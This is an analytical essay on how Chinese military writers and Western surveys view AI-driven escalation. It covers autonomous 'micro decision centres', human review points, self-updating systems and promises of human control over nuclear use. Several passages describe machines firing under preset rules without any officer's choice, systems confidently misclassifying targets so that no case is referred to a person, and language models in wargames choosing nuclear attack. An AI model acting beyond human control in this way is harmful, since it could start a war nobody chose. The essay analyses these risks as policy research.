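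Other contributors are more comfortable with uncertainty. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, writing in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, agree that a faster tempo makes war less certain. They advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan and accept a satisfactory one, chosen from several according to its current odds and drawbacks. This is sensible advice for moving a brigade, since a decent plan now may be better than a perfect one tomorrow. It is much riskier for deciding whether an attack is under way. In the invented example, a 70% chance that the report is true would justify firing if the brigades were the only means of retaliation, but the country would start a war by mistake three times in ten.

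### Safeguards for "micro decision centres"

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, who expected people to move out of the loop eventually, set out both the case for speed and its dangers in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026. They think a command tree, in which reports go up and orders come down level by level, is too slow for intelligentized war. They want commanders to exercise most of their control in advance, by writing rules of engagement, limits on authority and instructions for cooperation. Under these rules, decisions would be made by a mass of "micro decision centres", units and machines that observe, judge and act by themselves. This would make the system faster and allow it to keep working if the enemy destroyed part of it.

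Near the end they list risks, one of which resembles Xu and Yang's. They write that highly autonomous offensive weapons may lower the threshold of conflict, make misjudgment more likely and damage strategic stability. They also warn that nobody may notice a machine's mistake in time, because even its developers cannot fully follow its reasoning. They add that one failed unit could make the whole system collapse rapidly, and unlike Xu and Yang, they propose remedies for these risks.

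Some proposals would slow the system down by adding human review points to the chain of decisions, along with software that hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 500 drones each make one decision a minute and refer 2% of them. That is ten cases a minute, enough to keep ten officers busy if each case takes a minute. An enemy who learned what confuses the drones could use it to overload those officers. The more serious weakness is that a system can be confident and wrong. If false data has led it to classify a fishing fleet as a landing force, it may never refer the case to an officer.

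Sheng, Liang and Song also want systems to be thoroughly tested and proven stable before the army uses them. But earlier in the article they call for systems that keep learning during the war, so that they improve faster than the enemy's. A system that updates itself after every battle soon differs from the one that passed the test. The army could test each update before using it, and lose some of the advantage, or it could use the update untested. The three do not say which they would choose.

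Final human control is even harder to combine with Zhang and Meng's plan. They describe people as designers of rules and final arbiters, but a person outside the loop can only make decisions before or after the machines act. Suppose a rule lets patrol drones fire on any ship that aims a targeting radar at them. A nervous crew aims its radar at a drone, the drone fires, and when the ship fires back, the other drones treat this as a new attack. A battle has started without any officer choosing it, even though every drone followed its rules. It could also be hard to stop. Zhang and Meng praise networks that can go on fighting after the enemy has knocked out a headquarters, but such a network might also miss an order to cease fire.

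However, the most promising part of the proposal is that rules can restrain weapons as quickly as they release them. In a standoff, a commander could forbid all drones to fire first, or to attack early-warning radars and missile submarines, and the restriction would apply without further human decisions. If the other side then attacked, the commander would lose some drones and perhaps the initiative. Sheng, Liang and Song mention rules mainly as a way to act faster and do not discuss using them for restraint.

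International rules would fit their plan better, because they could reduce the need for speed. If both sides required a person to approve certain strikes, neither would fall behind by waiting, and the prisoner's dilemma would weaken somewhat. The three authors want a widely accepted framework with red lines for military AI, which China and the United States now have a channel to discuss. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays on AI in the two countries from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. But any limit on autonomy would be hard to verify. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a person's approval, and an update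 could quickly remove that requirement.

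## How common the concern is, and what it shows about the PLA

A handful of PLA Daily articles can show that the PLA tolerates warnings about fast, machine-driven escalation, but not how many people share the concern. Several researchers outside China have tried to find out by reading large numbers of Chinese texts on military AI. They disagree about how worried the Chinese writers are, largely because they chose their texts differently.

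### What the surveys found

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (Fedasiuk, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics from 2016 to 2020. These writers expected AI to make it easier to find and strike targets, and also to undermine strategic stability. The reasons they gave most often were that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and make it harder to retaliate after an attack.

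His CSET colleague Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using military AI. Many of the writers doubted that the systems could be trusted, and some feared that unreliable ones could start or escalate a war. But Bresnick chose these 59 because they discussed problems, so they are probably more pessimistic than Chinese military writing as a whole.

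He returned to the subject in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), which draws on more than 50 Chinese academic articles. He writes that the vast majority of the authors worried that faster operations and decisions left to machines could let a conflict spiral out of control. In almost every paper that mentioned escalation, the authors expected AI to make it harder to contain. He does not say how many papers mentioned it, and the finding would mean much less if only a few did.

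Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, avoided the problem of selection by reading all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily printed in 2023. His study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), appeared in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. AI came up in 132 of the articles, or 36%, and 40 described how it could help with military decisions, often by making them faster. Takagi also found warnings that military operations could outpace political leaders, so that a crisis spirals out of control and a war escalates unintentionally. Xu and Yang had expressed almost exactly the same fear. Takagi did not count these warnings, so their frequency cannot be compared with that of the hopes for better decisions.

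By contrast, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2025 study in *International Affairs*, found that caution was rare in 140 academic articles published between 1988 and 2022. The articles overwhelmingly urged China to embrace military AI without delay. Among the exceptions were Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

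The study included only articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. It would have missed Jia and Wang's article on AI and nuclear deterrence, whose title has only the first word. Bresnick searched the same database for a period that overlaps with the study's last three years, and he found a good deal of worry. The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because an author can want AI adopted quickly and still fear what it will do in a crisis, as Rong and Hu did. The fear seems to be common among Chinese authors who write about crises and stability, and much less common among those who write about what AI can do for the PLA.

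### Counting the promise of human control

In the largest count, which measures something slightly different, Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements that a human commander keeps the final say over AI-enabled operations. The number of articles with such assurances rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025 (about 19% a year), while the number of articles about AI rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513 (about 15% a year). For every 100 articles on AI, the newspaper printed 4.7 assurances in 2018 and 6.1 in 2025.

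Some of this increase is probably due to more articles linking AI to command. Their number roughly tripled over the same period, and a sentence about the commander's authority would naturally appear in them. The share of these articles that include the assurance barely rose.

Lim searched for keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The search cannot distinguish a worked-out argument from a slogan in the last paragraph, and it might also count articles that mention the human in the loop only to predict that humans will be removed from it. Lim accepts that the figures show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, not what officers privately believe. The figures also do not measure fear of escalation, since a writer can say that a commander will decide without considering what happens if the commander has only five minutes.

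### Whose AI the authors fear

The writers Fedasiuk studied were particularly afraid of American AI. They thought it could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose Chinese command systems and leave China less time to respond to an imminent attack. Their main examples were an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and programs for training and decision support. Fedasiuk found that they tended to overestimate what the United States could do. He compared their fears to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

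The implications of the concern depend on whose AI the writer has in mind. An officer who thinks the PLA's own software may misread a crisis has a reason to slow down, but one who thinks American software will leave China little time to respond has a reason to want faster Chinese software. A survey that counts both as concern about stability hides this difference. The writers Fedasiuk surveyed often used the gap with the United States to justify spending more on intelligent weapons.

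Hu Xiaofeng has expressed both attitudes. In 2025 he and Rong Ming warned that AGI could make striking first advantageous. In 2016 he had co-written an article on the military lessons of AlphaGo, which became the most cited of the 140 articles covered in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. In another article that year, he argued that an army that falls behind in intelligentization may never recover, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

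But fear of American AI does not always lead to faster decisions. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, Chinese analysts believe that American use of AI in nuclear command threatens China's ability to retaliate. The response the foundation describes includes making China's nuclear forces more mobile, which would ease the pressure to fire early.

Some of the worry is also about China's own systems. The writers Bresnick reviewed criticized the PLA's standards and its methods of testing AI. Others, in his later review, feared that any country in the race might field systems before testing them properly, and that autonomous weapons could push both sides toward "infinite escalation".

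### Who is warning

People at the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles on obstacles, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Academics elsewhere wrote 12, and most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Officers and military researchers therefore wrote about a third of the sample, which shows that doubts about AI are not confined to civilians. Bresnick does not claim that any of these authors had influence.

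The PLA authors he quotes on escalation work mainly at teaching and research institutions. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed. Both groups are less involved in doctrine than the Academy of Military Science. Rong and Hu's National Defense University is the most senior institution whose members have clearly given this warning.

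Bresnick thinks the warnings contradict the PLA's older ideas about war control, including the belief that China can benefit from escalation. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* still gave escalation control a prominent place. In 2024 he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official guidance, so the strategists who gave the warnings were probably arguing against doctrine without having changed it.

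In the surveys, operational units are mostly enthusiastic about AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers connected with the PLA. It found that PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. One came from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote that intelligent combat systems could enable "instant kills". None of the surveys describes a serving field commander warning about escalation, though a few articles cannot prove that field commanders worry less than professors do.

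### The apparent silence on nuclear escalation

*The rise of algorithmic war* (2026), an opinion article published in March 2026 in the Lebanese newspaper Annahar, said that China had no discussion of the nuclear escalation that AI might cause. The RAND study it was summarizing made a weaker claim. Wang and colleagues wrote that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation risks, but they did not single out nuclear ones, and they added that some Chinese experts outside the military had discussed escalation risks.

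Wang and colleagues also used very different sources from Fedasiuk, who set out to assess arguments about strategic stability. The 16 journals they list are nearly all technical, among them *Acta Automatica Sinica*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Science*. *China Military Science* is not on the list. In any country, an engineer who publishes a method for coordinating drones in such a journal has little reason to discuss how a crisis might end. For some articles, Wang and colleagues had only an abstract or summary, which would seldom mention risks discussed only at the end of the article. They searched PLA Daily and state television by keyword.

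There is good evidence that the concern did not disappear, although it could have faded between Fedasiuk's articles, which end in 2020, and RAND's, which run from January 2024 to July 2025. Rong and Hu's article warning about language models that launched nuclear attacks appeared in PLA Daily in January 2025, during RAND's period. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) cites a Chinese journal article from the spring of 2025 on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the United States and China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) also reports Chinese concerns that AI could intensify escalation and lead to nuclear use. By 2023 there was already enough Chinese writing on AI and nuclear decisions for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, to publish a bibliography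 of it.

The analysts Yuan surveys fear that AI will leave less time for decisions and produce false assessments from poor or biased data. They also say AI makes a crisis more uncertain, because its reasoning is hidden and neither side can predict what the other's AI will do. They have fairly little trust in AI and want people to remain central to nuclear command. Even so, like Jia and Wang, they are generally confident that nuclear powers can protect enough of their forces for strategic stability to hold.

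China therefore has a discussion of AI and nuclear escalation, but little of it appears in the journals where engineers explain how to speed up a strike. Wang and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest, fail to appreciate the risk, discuss it only in classified journals or leave it to civilians. The engineers may also see escalation as a problem for later, because RAND found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up the OODA loop and no reports of units doing so. If PLA researchers are leaving escalation to civilians, the warnings may never reach the people who decide when a machine must hand a decision to an officer.

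### Words and conduct

Sceptics can dismiss much of this as statements that carry no penalty and that a speaker would make whether or not he believed them. A public promise of human control invites this suspicion because it makes China look responsible and nobody can check it. Fedasiuk turned to journal articles partly to get around the problem. Specialists write these articles in Chinese for one another, and Bresnick thinks it unlikely that they would deliberately mislead their colleagues.

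He also points out that criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career. When an officer writes that the PLA tests its AI poorly, his willingness to take that risk is a reason to believe him. There is much less reason to believe an officer who writes that American AI threatens stability, since he is agreeing with official policy and risks nothing. Some warnings are written for foreigners. An article on China-US Focus, a website that publishes in English as well as Chinese, lists shorter decision times and a higher probability of escalation among the risks of military AI. But Chinese authors had been telling one another this since at least 2019, so they are very unlikely to have invented it for an American audience.

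The most prominent official promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was probably an easy promise to make, because Chinese experts, as Yuan describes them, saw no clear sign that any nuclear power intended to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. The promise covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, judge whether it is real and list the possible responses, leaving its leader to decide whether to launch based only on a machine's report. It also does not cover conventional weapons, although Xu and Yang feared a fast conventional strike on missile silos.

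On military AI more broadly, Yuan calls China's position ambivalent. A government white paper of November 2025 says all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. But China has declined to be bound by declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI, and some analysts think it wants to keep its options open. The United States also did not join the February 2026 declaration, so China's refusal does not show that it is unusually reckless.

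China's behaviour in crises is better evidence, because it has consequences. Bresnick notes that Beijing cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The following year it left calls from the American defence secretary unanswered during a dispute over a Chinese balloon. A government that feared escalation within minutes ought to want reliable crisis communication. American officials believe that China takes risks near American forces to make them change their lawful operations, and reliable crisis calls would make those risks less frightening. The two militaries reopened lines of communication in late 2023, but Bresnick found no indication that the scholars' warnings had changed how Beijing handles crises.

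Takagi offers one reason warnings might have so little effect. PLA authors who recognize the dangers of AI still expect it to create new forms of war in which today's problems may no longer matter. They compare these problems to the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early twentieth century, which seemed unsolvable until cars replaced horses. The comparison does not work for escalation, because even with faster software, the other government still has to guess whether an attack is coming.

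Another reason Lim doubts the promise of human control is that the PLA is running out of experienced officers. After China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission on 28 August 2026, only two of its seven members remained active, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. The Party then expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu, and The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported in September that key posts were still vacant. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) noted that newly promoted generals had taken over some important commands by August,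 but that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as products of Xi's distrust of his commanders. On this account, Xi doubts that they are competent and hopes that machines will compensate. This is an inference about Xi's motives, and the PLA was pursuing AI years before Xi purged these generals. The effect on a crisis is easier to predict. An acting commander whose predecessor is under investigation will hesitate to overrule software that his superiors have approved, which would turn human control into a formality.

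He may also refer every difficult decision to Xi, as the habit of centralized command that Kania described would encourage. That could slow the PLA down and leave time for a call to Washington. But units under attack cannot wait long for an answer. In a RAND study of Chinese military writings, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) note that the PLA itself expects future war to place growing demands on decision-makers. The PLA could give junior officers more freedom, or it could let machines apply prewritten rules, as Sheng, Liang and Song proposed.
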